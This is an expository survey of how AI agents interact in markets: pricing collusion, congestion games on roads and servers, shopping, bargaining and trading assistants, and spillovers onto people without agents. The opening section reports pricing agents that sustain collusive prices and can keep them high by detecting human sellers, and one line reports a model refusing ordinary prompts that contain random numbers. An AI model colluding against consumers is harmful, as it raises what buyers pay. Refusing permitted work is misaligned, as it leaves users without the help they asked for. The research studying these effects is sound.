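Many markets will have some sellers who still set prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies what happens to collusion when one seller stops using its agent. In its model, N sellers repeatedly choose a price between 0 and 1. The cheapest seller gets all the customers, and costs are zero, so a competitive price is close to 0. The agents start in an equilibrium, where no seller could earn noticeably more by changing its strategy. The price in such an equilibrium can be 1, for example if every agent threatens to lower its price permanently once anyone undercuts.

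In the model, the human seller only has to do about as well over many rounds as they would have done with the best single fixed price, which doesn't take a clever strategy.

Suppose there are ten sellers, who share the market equally at a price of 1 and so earn 0.1 each per round. One of them switches to pricing by hand. Because the agents were in equilibrium, this seller can't earn noticeably more than 0.1 after switching. Now consider a fixed price of 0.5. If the rivals' lowest price were above 0.5 in more than 20% of rounds, the human could have earned more than 0.1 by always charging 0.5. So the rivals' lowest price can be above 0.5 in at most 20% of rounds. More generally, it can be above any price p in at most a fraction 1/(Np) of rounds. Adding this up over all prices from 0 to 1 gives

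average market price ≤ (1 + ln N)/N.

One human brings the price down from 1 to at most 0.33 when there are ten sellers, and to at most 0.06 when there are 100. Collina and colleagues prove that the same formula holds whenever the seller who switches was earning no more than the median profit. If several sellers switch, leaving M human sellers, the price is at most M/e^(M−1), regardless of what they earned before or what the agents do. This limit is 0.74 for two human sellers, 0.20 for four and 0.09 for five.

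With only two sellers, the formula gives a limit of 0.85, so one human seller offers little guaranteed protection in a two-station town. The German data look better than this worst case, since margins did not rise where one station kept setting prices without the software. But petrol stations differ from the model, because a station that charges a cent more than its rival doesn't lose all its customers.

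Laboratory experiments give mixed results. Collina and colleagues cite two in which prices rose as more sellers used AI agents. They also cite one in which prices could be lower in markets with both people and agents than in markets with only people, because people and agents had trouble coordinating.

The theoretical protection disappears if the agents can detect which sellers are human and change their strategies accordingly. Collina and colleagues show that prices can then stay high after one seller switches, no matter how many sellers there are.

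## Choosing roads and servers: identical agents given the same information

Two rival petrol stations earn more when both keep their prices high. Commuters and computing jobs, by contrast, do better when they choose differently, because a road or a server gets worse as more of them pick it. Copies of one model that receive the same information are badly suited to spreading out across the options.

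### Crowded bars and identical algorithms

In what economists call a congestion game, the value of each option depends on how many others choose it. In the simplest version, commuters choose between two identical roads. An even split gives the shortest average journey, and no driver can then gain by switching alone. But an even split is hard to reach because drivers can't tell from the roads themselves which one to take.

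The El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur described in 1994, shows why a forecast doesn't solve this. People decide separately whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. If they all believe a forecast that the bar will be quiet, they all go and it is packed, and if they all believe it will be packed, nobody goes. To fill the bar to the right level, people have to rely on different forecasts, react differently to the same one, or choose at random.

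Kleinberg and Raghavan study a newer idea, algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. In experiments reported in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, pairs of players answered open questions, such as naming a city, and earned a reward if their answers differed. Pairs of people gave the same answer 3.5% of the time, while pairs of copies of one language model gave the same answer 27% of the time. Pairing different models reduced the matches, as did raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, but neither change brought the rate down to the human level.

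### One warning on a two-road commute

Ezaki and colleagues tested the two-road game with 50 agents over 60 simulated mornings in 2026. If n of N commuters take a road, the journey on it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. That is 60 minutes when half of them take it and 100 when all of them do. If a share p takes the first road, the average over all commuters is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

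An even split therefore gives an average of 60 minutes, and an imbalance in either direction raises it. If all 50 commuters flipped a fair coin each morning, the average would be 60.8 minutes.

All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Every morning, each agent received the rules, its own routes and journey times for the past five days, and a traffic broadcast. The researchers also instructed each agent to consider how other drivers might react. Agents could not communicate. The researchers compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of each.

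| Broadcast | Average journey (minutes) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Almost all changed roads every morning |
| Yesterday's journey times | 71 | About 70% took the road that had been faster |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | Split fairly evenly |
| The tip and a warning | 95 | About 96% used the same road |

The one-sentence warning told agents that "many drivers are expected to see this same information" and might crowd onto the recommended road. Almost all the agents avoided that road, so it stayed empty and the next morning's broadcast recommended it again. In one run, 89% of the reasons agents gave for their choices mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road.

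Suppose 47 agents are on one road and three on the other. The 47 each take 95.2 minutes. If one of them switched, it would share the other road with three agents and take 26.4 minutes, saving 69 minutes. The agents rarely switched, even though they could see their own slow journeys. In similar runs with 20 agents, those that had a slow journey switched roads the next morning only 3% of the time. The few that tried the empty road and had a fast journey went straight back to the crowded one. Extending the runs to 100 mornings changed nothing.

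After 30 mornings, the researchers replaced the warning with a broadcast of the previous day's journey times. The next day, at least 96% of the agents chose the road that had been empty, and it jammed. The swings then got smaller, and the average journey time fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

### Why a small test would recommend the warning

Ezaki and colleagues also varied how many agents in groups of 20 got the warning. The other agents received yesterday's journey times. The second column below shows the observed average journey time. The researchers did not report separate times for warned and unwarned agents in these groups, so the last two columns give rough estimates. These assume that unwarned agents take yesterday's emptier road 70% of the time and warned agents 4% of the time, as they did when everyone got the same broadcast.

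| Warned agents out of 20 | Everyone (observed) | Warned agents (calculated) | Unwarned agents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | – | 66 |
| 1 | not tested | 48 | 65 |
| 5 | 65 | 57 | 61 |
| 10 | 69 | 70 | 56 |
| 15 | 80 | 82 | 51 |
| 20 | 95 | 94 | – |

When only one agent is warned, about 13 of the other 19 head for yesterday's emptier road and crowd it. The warned agent usually takes the other road and saves about 17 minutes compared with those agents. A pilot with five warned agents would also look good, because the group's average journey falls from 71 to 65 minutes. Either result would seem to support warning everyone, but that would raise the average to 95 minutes.

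The warning helps when only a few agents get it, because unwarned agents overreact to yesterday's times and a few agents doing the opposite even out the traffic. If a share x of agents gets the warning, the share taking yesterday's emptier road is 0.7(1 − x) + 0.04x, which is half when x is about 30%. Journeys then take equally long on both roads, so the warning is most useful to the group when it no longer benefits the agents that receive it. If more agents than that are warned, most agents take yesterday's busier road, and it becomes the slower one again.

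When half the agents are warned, the group averages 69 minutes, which is still slightly better than with no warnings. But in the calculation, warned agents take 14 minutes longer than unwarned ones. A test at that share should therefore compare the two groups as well as track the average.

Most of the calculated averages are too low because the calculation leaves out variation from one morning to the next. The observed averages come from only three runs at each share, but a larger set of runs with 50 agents showed the same pattern. In that set, the average journey was shortest, at about 64 minutes, when 12 agents got the warning. The design is similar to two-stage randomisation, and it takes few resources to run when both the roads and the drivers are simulated.

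### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play the same game in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for short journeys. Half the groups saw yesterday's journey times and half saw the tip with the warning. The average journey was 62 minutes with either broadcast, the same as would be expected if each of the 20 players had chosen by flipping a fair coin.

People stayed balanced between the roads at least partly because their habits differed. Some usually took the recommended road, others usually avoided it, and these habits were fairly stable. On average, people took it 51% of the time. In comparable groups of agents that got the warning, 98 out of 100 agents took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of mornings. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents were instructed to anticipate other drivers and the people were not.

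Another 240 people shared the roads with agents. They knew that some players were AI, but not how many. Everyone got the tip and the warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average | Agents' average | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | about 96 | about 96 |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, choosing the recommended road 65% of the time with five agents in the group and 91% with 15. But five people were too few to balance the traffic. With all 15 agents on one road and all five people on the other, the formula gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, which is close to what happened.

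Suppose each agent drives for a client, who is delayed whenever the agent is. A trial in which a quarter of drivers used agents would show no difference between users and non-users, and almost no change in the average journey time. Yet replacing all the drivers with agents adds about 34 minutes to the average journey. When three quarters of drivers use agents, the spillover saves people without agents 18 minutes, whereas job seekers in France who missed out on counselling were worse off because others received it.

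Imbalance grew with the share of agents in all eight sets of groups the researchers compared. They recruited participants over only a few nights, so the eight sets may not be fully independent. The all-human and all-agent groups in the table also played at other times.

### Other models and other wording

The size of the warning's effect depended heavily on the model and on whether the model reasoned before answering. In the table, a run counts as locked if the split averaged at least 75 to 25, no more than 20% of agents switched per day, and the same road had the majority for at least ten days in a row.

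| Model and setting | Tip (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) | Locked runs with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 64 | 95 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92 | 90 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 89 | 0 of 5 |
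| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79 | 83 | 0 of 5 |

Reasoning reduced the damage in the older GPT model. In the newer GPT-6 Luna, it made agents avoid the recommended road even without the warning. Claude and Gemini did not settle on one road, although three of the five Claude runs with the warning missed the cut-off for switching by less than one percentage point. Neither model was a safe choice for a shared road, because both did worse than GPT-5.4 mini when given only the tip.

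The wording of the warning also mattered. One paraphrase left the average at 95 minutes, another reduced it to 83, and a more forceful version raised it to almost 100. Adding yesterday's journey times lowered the average to 86 minutes for agents that had the warning, but raised it from 64 to 80 for agents that had only the tip.

The same message format can also have opposite effects on different models. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents move around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse pattern when their influence on each other was strong. A test result for one model and one message format is therefore weak evidence about another model or a redesigned message.

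### Nine jobs and two servers

A road slows gradually as it fills, whereas a server with a fixed capacity rejects requests once it is full. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each to complete on either of two simulated servers, A and B. Server A was down at first and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable.

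In the main test, a program made all the early choices so that every group reached the last round in the same state. Nine jobs were left, and server A had room for six and server B for two. All nine agents saw a record showing that A had just completed a request. Each could choose A, choose B or wait, without knowing what the others chose. If a server got too many requests, a lottery decided which to reject.

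If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

C(m, b) = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

If all nine choose A, the servers handle C(9, 0) = 6 + 0 = 6 jobs. A rejects three jobs while B sits idle. If seven choose A and two choose B, the servers handle C(7, 2) = 6 + 2 = 8 jobs, the most they can.

If the other eight agents all choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of success there but is certain to succeed on B. Choosing A still looks sensible, because it is the larger server and has a record of working.

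Agents that can't communicate could try to spread out by choosing at random. If each picks A with probability 7/9, the split averages seven to two but varies from one round to the next.

| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 26.8% |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 30.6% |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 20.4% |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 8.7% |
| 4 or fewer | 5 or more | 6 or fewer | 3.0% |

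Weighting each result by its probability gives an expected 7.37 completed jobs. The best possible probability, about 0.74, gives 7.40. Independent choices can therefore recover most, but not all, of the two jobs lost when everyone picks A.

None of the five models in the main comparison reached 7.40 completed jobs. Agents running on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their requests to A and completed about six jobs. Those running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent two thirds to the smaller server and completed 4.88. The nine agents in a group had the same prompt, so when a model strongly favored one server, nearly all of its agents chose that server.

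Useful information can leave the group worse off. In a version where A recovered to a capacity of only three, Luna's agents sent 36% of their requests to A when they had no record of its success, and completed 4.71 of the nine jobs (a 52% chance of success for each agent). If one agent had learned that A was working and gone there, while the other eight chose independently as before, it would have succeeded about 79% of the time. When all nine saw the record, they sent 91% of their requests to A and completed only 3.75 jobs (a 42% chance for each agent). The one-agent estimate is therefore a gain of 27 percentage points, while the total effect is a loss of about 10.

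The record helped Sol when A's capacity was six, raising its result from 2.12 jobs to 6.00, because Sol's agents had hardly tried A without it. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs were left, or when agents had a second round to try again.

### The same numbers, dealt out differently

Identical agents with identical prompts can make different choices only by chance. Another way to get different choices is to give each agent a different input, which engineers and game theorists call breaking symmetry. Ezaki and colleagues tested this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without telling the agents what it was for.

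The experiment used 24 numbers and showed each to nine agents. In one condition, the nine agents shown the same number were in the same group. In the other, they were in nine different groups, so everyone in a group had a different number. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

| Model | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
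|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

A test that looked at agents one at a time could not have found this difference. The two conditions with numbers used the same set of prompts, and Sol's agents chose A almost equally often in both, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Giving all the agents in a group the same number correlated their choices, which widened the spread of total demand without changing its average. In 17 of the 24 groups that shared a number, all nine of Sol's agents chose A. In the other seven, most or all chose B, and the group completed between two and four jobs.

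In another test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari studied this habit more closely in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026). Each agent in a group of four decided whether to take part in an activity, and the goal was for a third of them to take part. Each prompt could also include an identifier, a long code of the kind software attaches to records. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read the code as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

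This works well if every agent has its own random code. When all four agents shared a code, they made the same choice in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's, compared with about 20% if they had chosen independently. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced these figures to 61% and 69%, still far above chance.

Giving each agent a different code can also fail. A common type of identifier begins with the time of its creation, so codes made in the same millisecond start with the same digits. The codes in the experiment all fell in the lowest 1% of the range, and more than 90% of the agents took part instead of the intended third. When each agent got its own random number instead, the three models in this test took part if the number was below one third and stayed out otherwise, in all 768 cases.

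A developer could therefore use ordinary software to generate a new random number for each agent, then check that the model uses it. Haiku ignored the numbers in the server game, and Opus refused to answer a third of the time when the prompt contained a random number.

An explicit rule can help when models ignore the number. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and all the others to choose A. Haiku and Sol followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A looser rule, which let the other agents choose freely, had inconsistent effects on Luna. Completed jobs fell from 6.25 to 5.25 when agents didn't know how many rivals they had, but rose from 7.12 to 7.67 in a separate test where they did.

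Even the strict rule falls short of eight jobs, because some groups have more agents with low numbers than others. To complete eight every time, the agents need assigned roles. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinator that assigns jobs one by one and tracks the remaining capacity, but they have not tested it.

### Would a mix of models help?

Using several models can also make agents differ, but only if the models respond differently to the same input. Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models the same codes. In 91–95% of cases, the models agreed on whether to take part, compared with 53% expected by chance. A group that mixes these models might therefore behave much like copies of one model, although the researchers did not test mixed groups.

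Johnson argues that diversity can make matters worse when capacity is scarce. His seven agents ran on very small, old language models from three families, none with more than 410 million parameters. Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent demand, and a program that knew the capacity turned this prediction into the probability that the agent would try to use the resource. Some agents tended to act on the prediction and others to do the opposite. An agent scored a point for getting access, or for holding back when the resource was overloaded.

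In the version where agents could also join others with similar tendencies, they typically formed two opposing blocs of three, with one agent left over. If each agent tries to use the resource half the time, seven independent agents produce a variance in demand of 7/4. With independent blocs of three, three and one, the variance is (9 + 9 + 1)/4, or 19/4, and with a single herd of seven it is 49/4. A bloc of three acting together overloads a resource with room for two, but fits in one with room for four.

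Individual agents can do well in a system that is failing. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, but the agents that acted on their predictions won 84% of the time. They could win by holding back while too many others used the resource. Someone who tested one of these agents by its own score would have rated it highly.

The evidence that diversity does harm is weaker than it sounds. When capacity was scarce, the varied agents did worse than the coin flips with well-chosen odds, but not worse than identical agents that learned. (Even those coin flips would overload a resource with room for two in about 32% of rounds.) The experiment shows that a mix of models can do worse than well-tuned random choice, but it gives no reason to expect copies of one model to do better than a mix.

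## Shopping and bargaining assistants: what happens to people without one

In the road game, people without an agent gained when most other drivers had one. Shoppers without an assistant could gain or lose, depending on how sellers respond. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a randomised marketplace experiment in which an assistant that showed full prices eliminated most of the overpayment caused by hidden fees. Sellers wouldn't notice if one customer stopped overpaying, but they would have a reason to change their prices if half of all customers stopped paying a fee.

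### Two ways to change everyone's price

*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) surveys models of markets where only some customers are "savvy". An assistant can make its user savvy in two ways, which have opposite effects on everyone else.

It can avoid a fee. Suppose renting out a car costs a company $80 a day, and companies add a $12 extra that nobody wants. Assistants cancel it and everyone else pays it. Competition keeps profits at zero, and companies can't tell the two groups of customers apart. If a share s of customers have assistants, only 1 − s pay for the extra, so

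advertised price = 80 − 12(1 − s).

Users pay this price, and everyone else pays $12 more.

An assistant can also compare prices. Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to supply and is worth $100 to every customer. People without an assistant pick a seller at random. If nobody compares, both sellers charge $100, and if everybody does, competition drives the price to zero. When only some people compare, each seller keeps varying its price, because a high price earns more from people who don't compare and a low price wins those who do. The table shows average payments in both examples.

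| Share with an assistant | Avoiding a fee: users | Avoiding a fee: others | Comparing prices: users | Comparing prices: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | $68.00 | $80.00 | $100 | $100 |
| 10% | $69.20 | $81.20 | $87 | $90 |
| 50% | $74.00 | $86.00 | $45 | $55 |
| 90% | $78.80 | $90.80 | $9 | $16 |
| Everyone | $80.00 | – | $0 | – |

In the fee example, users pay $12 less than non-users no matter what share of customers use an assistant, but the average payment stays at $80. Even a trial covering 90% of customers would show a $12 benefit if it only compared users with non-users. In the price-comparison example, the first user saves nothing, but universal use saves everyone $100.

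### A simulated car-rental market

Huang and Xiao simulated car rental markets to study the first problem. Each market has 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models. Renters need a car for a day of errands, and those who don't get one pay $120 for taxis. Sellers charge about $70 for a rental that costs them $80, and make up the difference with two fees in a twenty-clause contract.

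One fee, of up to $15, applies when a renter returns the car without enough fuel. Only the renter can avoid it, by driving to a petrol station. The other fee, of up to $12, pays for a pre-selected bundle of extras that renters can cancel online before a deadline. In tests, renters without an assistant cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant with permission to cancel raised this to 97%.

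The researchers gave assistants to a random half of the renters and tracked 20 of the others, who never got one. They did not test any other share. Each market first ran for eight periods without assistants. The researchers then copied it and ran the copies for 24 more periods, with or without assistants, and with sellers either free to respond or held to their earlier terms. The same renters faced the same days in every copy, so the simulation shows both potential outcomes for each renter, which no real experiment can do.

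Sellers could change the daily rate, the fees, how prominently they displayed the fees and how hard it was to cancel the extras. They could not see who had an assistant.

| Change in spending per renter per day | Sellers frozen | Sellers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Renters with an assistant | −$13.70 | −$8.70 |
| Renters without one | $0 (assumed) | +$0.40 |
| Average of all renters | −$6.90 | −$4.20 |

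The bottom row is a calculation that assumes that assistants affect other renters only through the sellers' terms, and that all renters without an assistant fared like the 20 the researchers tracked.

A one-agent estimate of users' savings would be close to $13.70, but the sellers' response cut those savings by more than a third. Assistants cost sellers $4.30 in fees per rental when sellers couldn't respond. Sellers who could respond raised the daily rate by $4.40, which alone would have more than replaced the lost revenue. But they also cut both fees, so they recovered only about 55% of the loss (plus or minus 31 percentage points).

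The fee cuts explain why other renters' spending barely changed. These renters paid the higher daily rate, but the share of their rentals on which they paid for the extras fell by 30 percentage points. In the simple fee example, by contrast, the extra stays at $12 no matter how many people avoid it. Huang and Xiao forecast that other renters would pay $3.60 more, based on a market where fixed rules replaced the language models.

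The estimate of $0.40 has a 95% interval from about −$0.60 to +$1.30, which excludes the forecast. But the estimate combines two batches of markets with conflicting results. The first ten markets showed a loss of $1.71 (±1.61) for other renters, and the next twenty showed a gain of $0.28 (±1.14). The paper also includes the second batch in its results but elsewhere describes it as still running. It is safer to conclude that the harm to other renters was small in this market than that there was none.

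Part of the users' $8.70 saving may not carry over to real people. About $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from getting a car at all. Without an assistant, these renters had no car on 15% of days, because the language model could use up its free hours without finishing a booking. Real people may rarely do this. On the first day, lower bills saved users roughly $10, about three quarters of the total saving. The sellers' response therefore removed about half of the saving from lower bills, which is the part more likely to carry over to people.

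### The sellers' model mattered more than the assistant

Huang and Xiao reran the market with different models and rules. When they replaced only the sellers' model, sellers charged no fees 87% of the time. When a second family of models played every role, renters without assistants saved $4.70 (±2.0) after assistants arrived. Across seven versions of the market, the more these renters had been paying in fees before assistants arrived, the worse they tended to do afterward. This pattern fits Armstrong's model, but Huang and Xiao designed the seven versions themselves, and only two showed a clear gain or loss for renters without assistants.

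In another test, the researchers told sellers in six markets that pricing software would set their fees. Sellers charged no fees 89% of the time, up from 19%. The assistant's benefit to its users, averaged over all 24 periods, fell from $10.40 to $5.10. Most of this drop came from users paying more, because an unavoidable daily rate had replaced a fee they could avoid. The results were too uncertain to show whether renters without assistants gained.

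### Bargaining with people who declined the AI

When people bargain directly, one person's assistant can affect another without any change in market prices. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested this with 243 people in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Each group played three games in random order, with a different AI tool in each:

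- an advisor, which suggested a move that the player could change;
- a coach, which commented on a move the player had drafted;
- a delegate, which made the move without asking for approval.

Everyone in a group had access to the same tool and decided each turn whether to use it. The other players couldn't see who was using AI. The researchers compared the results with 72 all-human groups from an earlier study. The table gives the differences from those groups, with standard errors in brackets. Scores are shares of the largest gain the group could have made, and "decliners" are people who made all their own proposals in that game.

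| Tool offered | Whole group (baseline 0.537) | Decliners (baseline 0.179 per person) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 (0.040) | −0.017 (0.022) |
| Coach | +0.026 (0.040) | +0.012 (0.020) |
| Delegate | +0.084 (0.040) | +0.039 (0.020) |

Only the delegate seems to have helped, and even that is uncertain, because the group result's p-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after correcting for the three comparisons. The researchers think the other tools helped less because people ignored their advice or changed the suggested trades to be more cautious. Even so, 44% of players said they would choose the advisor for another game, while only 19% said they would choose the delegate.

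In games with the delegate, people who declined it scored 0.218 and people who used it scored 0.201. Both groups beat the all-human average of 0.179, though comparing them only with each other would suggest that delegating hurts. The 0.039 difference between decliners and the all-human average estimates the spillover effect, because it compares people who made their own proposals among AI users with people who did so where nobody had AI.

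This estimate is valid only if the decliners would have scored 0.179 in an all-human game. But they chose to decline, so they may have been better bargainers to begin with. Two very different explanations fit the averages equally well:

- If decliners were typical players, other people's delegates raised their scores by 0.039, and users gained 0.022.
- If decliners would have scored 0.218 anyway, there was no spillover. Users would then have averaged only 0.158 without the delegate, so it gained them 0.043.

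Zhu and colleagues also get 0.043 for users by dividing the average gain among everyone with access (0.028) by the share who used the delegate (65%). This is valid only if people who declined the delegate gained nothing, so the result can't be combined with a spillover of 0.039.

The researchers think at least part of the decliners' advantage came from the kind of players who declined. In the advisor games, players accepted almost as many AI-assisted proposals, of similar quality, but decliners gained nothing. Players who wanted no AI in future also found the game less demanding, and such players tended to score higher.

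Two-stage randomisation would avoid this self-selection. Researchers could offer the delegate to none, one or two members of each group and compare the scores of those who got no offer.

The chip game may also be unusually favourable to bystanders, because trades could benefit everyone. When two people haggle over a price, whatever one gains the other loses. In Anthropic's week-long *Project Deal* marketplace, Claude agents bargained on behalf of the company's employees. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, sellers with the stronger Opus model got $2.68 more per item and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, in deals averaging about $22. Participants did not clearly notice when a weaker model put them at a disadvantage. If everyone had Opus, these price advantages should mostly cancel, but Opus agents also closed about two more deals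 each, and that gain could remain.

Hadfield and Koh raise a worse possibility. A person can often get better terms by sending an agent that is less eager to agree. If both sides do this, they may miss deals that would have benefited both.

### Why a more accurate buyer can end up worse off

Sellers can respond to AI buyers by making prices harder to work out. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) studies this in a simulated market where two sellers offer subscriptions. Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units. It also chooses whether to describe its charges plainly, with the clauses reordered, or with quantities that need converting, but the wording never changes what the customer pays.

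Ning compared two ways of helping a small language model choose. In the calculator version, the model turned each contract into a formula, and a program worked out the totals and picked the better offer. In the other version, the model got the correct totals and made the choice itself. The calculator version made the best choice 84% of the time, and the other version did so 69% of the time. Buyers also ended up about five units better off with the calculator version when Ning gave every combination of markups and wordings equal weight.

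Real sellers would not use every combination equally often. Suppose one seller charges a markup of 4 and reorders its clauses. The table shows the other seller's average profit when it used the wording that earned it the most against each buyer.

| Type of buyer | Markup of 4 | No markup |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator (clauses reordered) | 28.2 | 20.4 |
| Correct totals (plain wording) | 31.9 | 34.2 |

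A price cut raises a seller's earnings only if it wins enough extra sales. It doesn't with the calculator buyer, so the seller keeps its markup, but the seller earns more by dropping the markup when facing the buyer with correct totals. Wording also affects how much a seller earns from the calculator buyer. With a markup of 4, a seller earns 28.2 with reordered clauses and 17.7 with plain wording, even though the price is the same.

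One of the calculator's mistakes shows how this can happen. One subscription was worth 288 to the buyer and cost 166.8, and a second was worth 348 and cost 288, so the first was the better deal by 61.2 units. The model left some charges out of its formulas. The program did the arithmetic correctly, but the resulting totals of 129 and 162 made the second subscription look better.

Ning then calculated an equilibrium in markups and wordings for each type of buyer, using the one worst for buyers where there were several. Sellers kept a markup of 4 for the calculator buyer and dropped it for the buyer with correct totals. Buyers gained 32.9 units with the calculator and 53.1 with correct totals. Most of the difference went to the sellers, whose combined profit was 14.5 units higher with the calculator.

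The ranking is fragile: when Ning redrew the scenarios and solved the game again, the advantage of correct totals ranged from −13 to +34 units. The study used one small model, and someone would have to pay to produce the correct totals. The study shows that seller responses can reverse the ranking of two assistants, but not how often they would. Both versions still left buyers better off than the same model working alone with a moderate amount of reasoning, which ended with a loss of 1.1 units.

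Judging AI agents by their accuracy can also understate how much they benefit consumers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which errors in the agents' choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

All of Ning's buyers used the same assistant, so the study didn't measure what happens to people without one. If sellers couldn't tell which customers had assistants, they would choose one set of markups and wording for the whole mix of customers. The result would then depend on the share who had assistants.

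### What field data would have to show

The rental market's results may not carry over to real shops, because its simulated renters read the contract terms unusually often. They did so on 83% of days, while Huang and Xiao cite a study that found only 0.1–1% of shoppers open a licence agreement. When the researchers replaced these renters with simple programs that didn't read the terms, half of the sellers obstructed cancellation, and renters without assistants paid $5.60 more. That figure's margin of error includes zero, but renters who don't read the terms may be closer to real ones.

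Real sellers might also obstruct assistants more than the simulated ones did. A rule that customers could cancel only by phone cut assistants' success rate to 13%, but few sellers in the main simulation obstructed cancellation. Prices were still changing by about $2.10 per period when the simulation ended, so the final figures don't describe a settled market.

A rental platform could measure these effects with two-stage randomisation across cities. It would need to record the full bill for every renter, with or without an assistant, and the people who gave up without renting. It would also need to track each seller's rates, fees and cancellation rules over time. The trial would have to last long enough for sellers to revise their contracts, which might take months.

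Cities would make good test markets only if sellers set prices locally. If a chain had one national price list, any price change it made in response to the assistants would also reach the comparison cities, and the trial would not detect it. The platform could instead vary the share of assisted customers across product types that sellers price separately.

It would also be hard to measure the effect precisely. Huang and Xiao could replay the same days with and without assistants, and they still needed 30 markets to measure the effect on other renters to within about a dollar. A real platform can't replay a day, so it would probably need many more markets.

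Sellers may also change what they sell. *Price Salience and Product Choice* analyses a field experiment on the ticket site StubHub, where showing fees upfront led people to buy fewer and lower-quality tickets. When fees were less visible, sellers listed better tickets. A platform that tracked only prices would miss this change in listings, and could also miss effects on later shoppers. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models how assistants change what customers learn about products before and after buying. How much this helps the next customer depends on what the platform observes and shares.

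## Trading agents: better prices and shared errors

A trading agent changes prices directly, whereas a shopping assistant changes them only if sellers respond to it. An order to buy a share pushes its price up slightly, and an order to sell pushes it down. Copies that trade on the same news can therefore use up the profit available from it. They can also make prices more accurate, or less accurate if they all make the same mistake.

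### What a backtest leaves out

Developers usually test a trading agent with a backtest, which calculates how much the agent would have made by trading at past prices. Its simulated orders can't move those prices, and neither can orders from other people using the same model. A backtest is therefore a one-agent estimate, even if it covers thousands of shares over many years. Many tests also leave out simpler costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading agents, and only 47 reported transaction costs.

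Suppose news shows that a share trading at $100 is worth $101, and the price will get there by evening. Copies of one agent read the news. Each buys 1,000 shares at the same moment and sells them in the evening for $101. Each copy's order raises the price they all pay by one cent, and fees come to 20 cents a share. With n copies,

profit per share = $1.00 − $0.20 − $0.01 × n.

| Copies | Price paid | Profit per share | Combined profit | Gap between price paid and value |
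|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.01 | $0.79 | $790 | $0.99 |
| 40 | $100.40 | $0.40 | $16,000 | $0.60 |
| 80 | $100.80 | $0 | $0 | $0.20 |
| 100 | $101.00 | −$0.20 | −$20,000 | $0 |
| 150 | $101.50 | −$0.70 | −$105,000 | $0.50 |

A backtest shows a profit of 80 cents a share. A more careful backtest subtracts the one cent that the agent's own buying adds to the price, which leaves 79 cents. When 80 copies buy, their combined effect on the price eliminates the profit. Agents that watched the price while buying would stop at $100.80. They lose money only if they commit to their orders at the same time, like the nine agents that all sent their jobs to one server.

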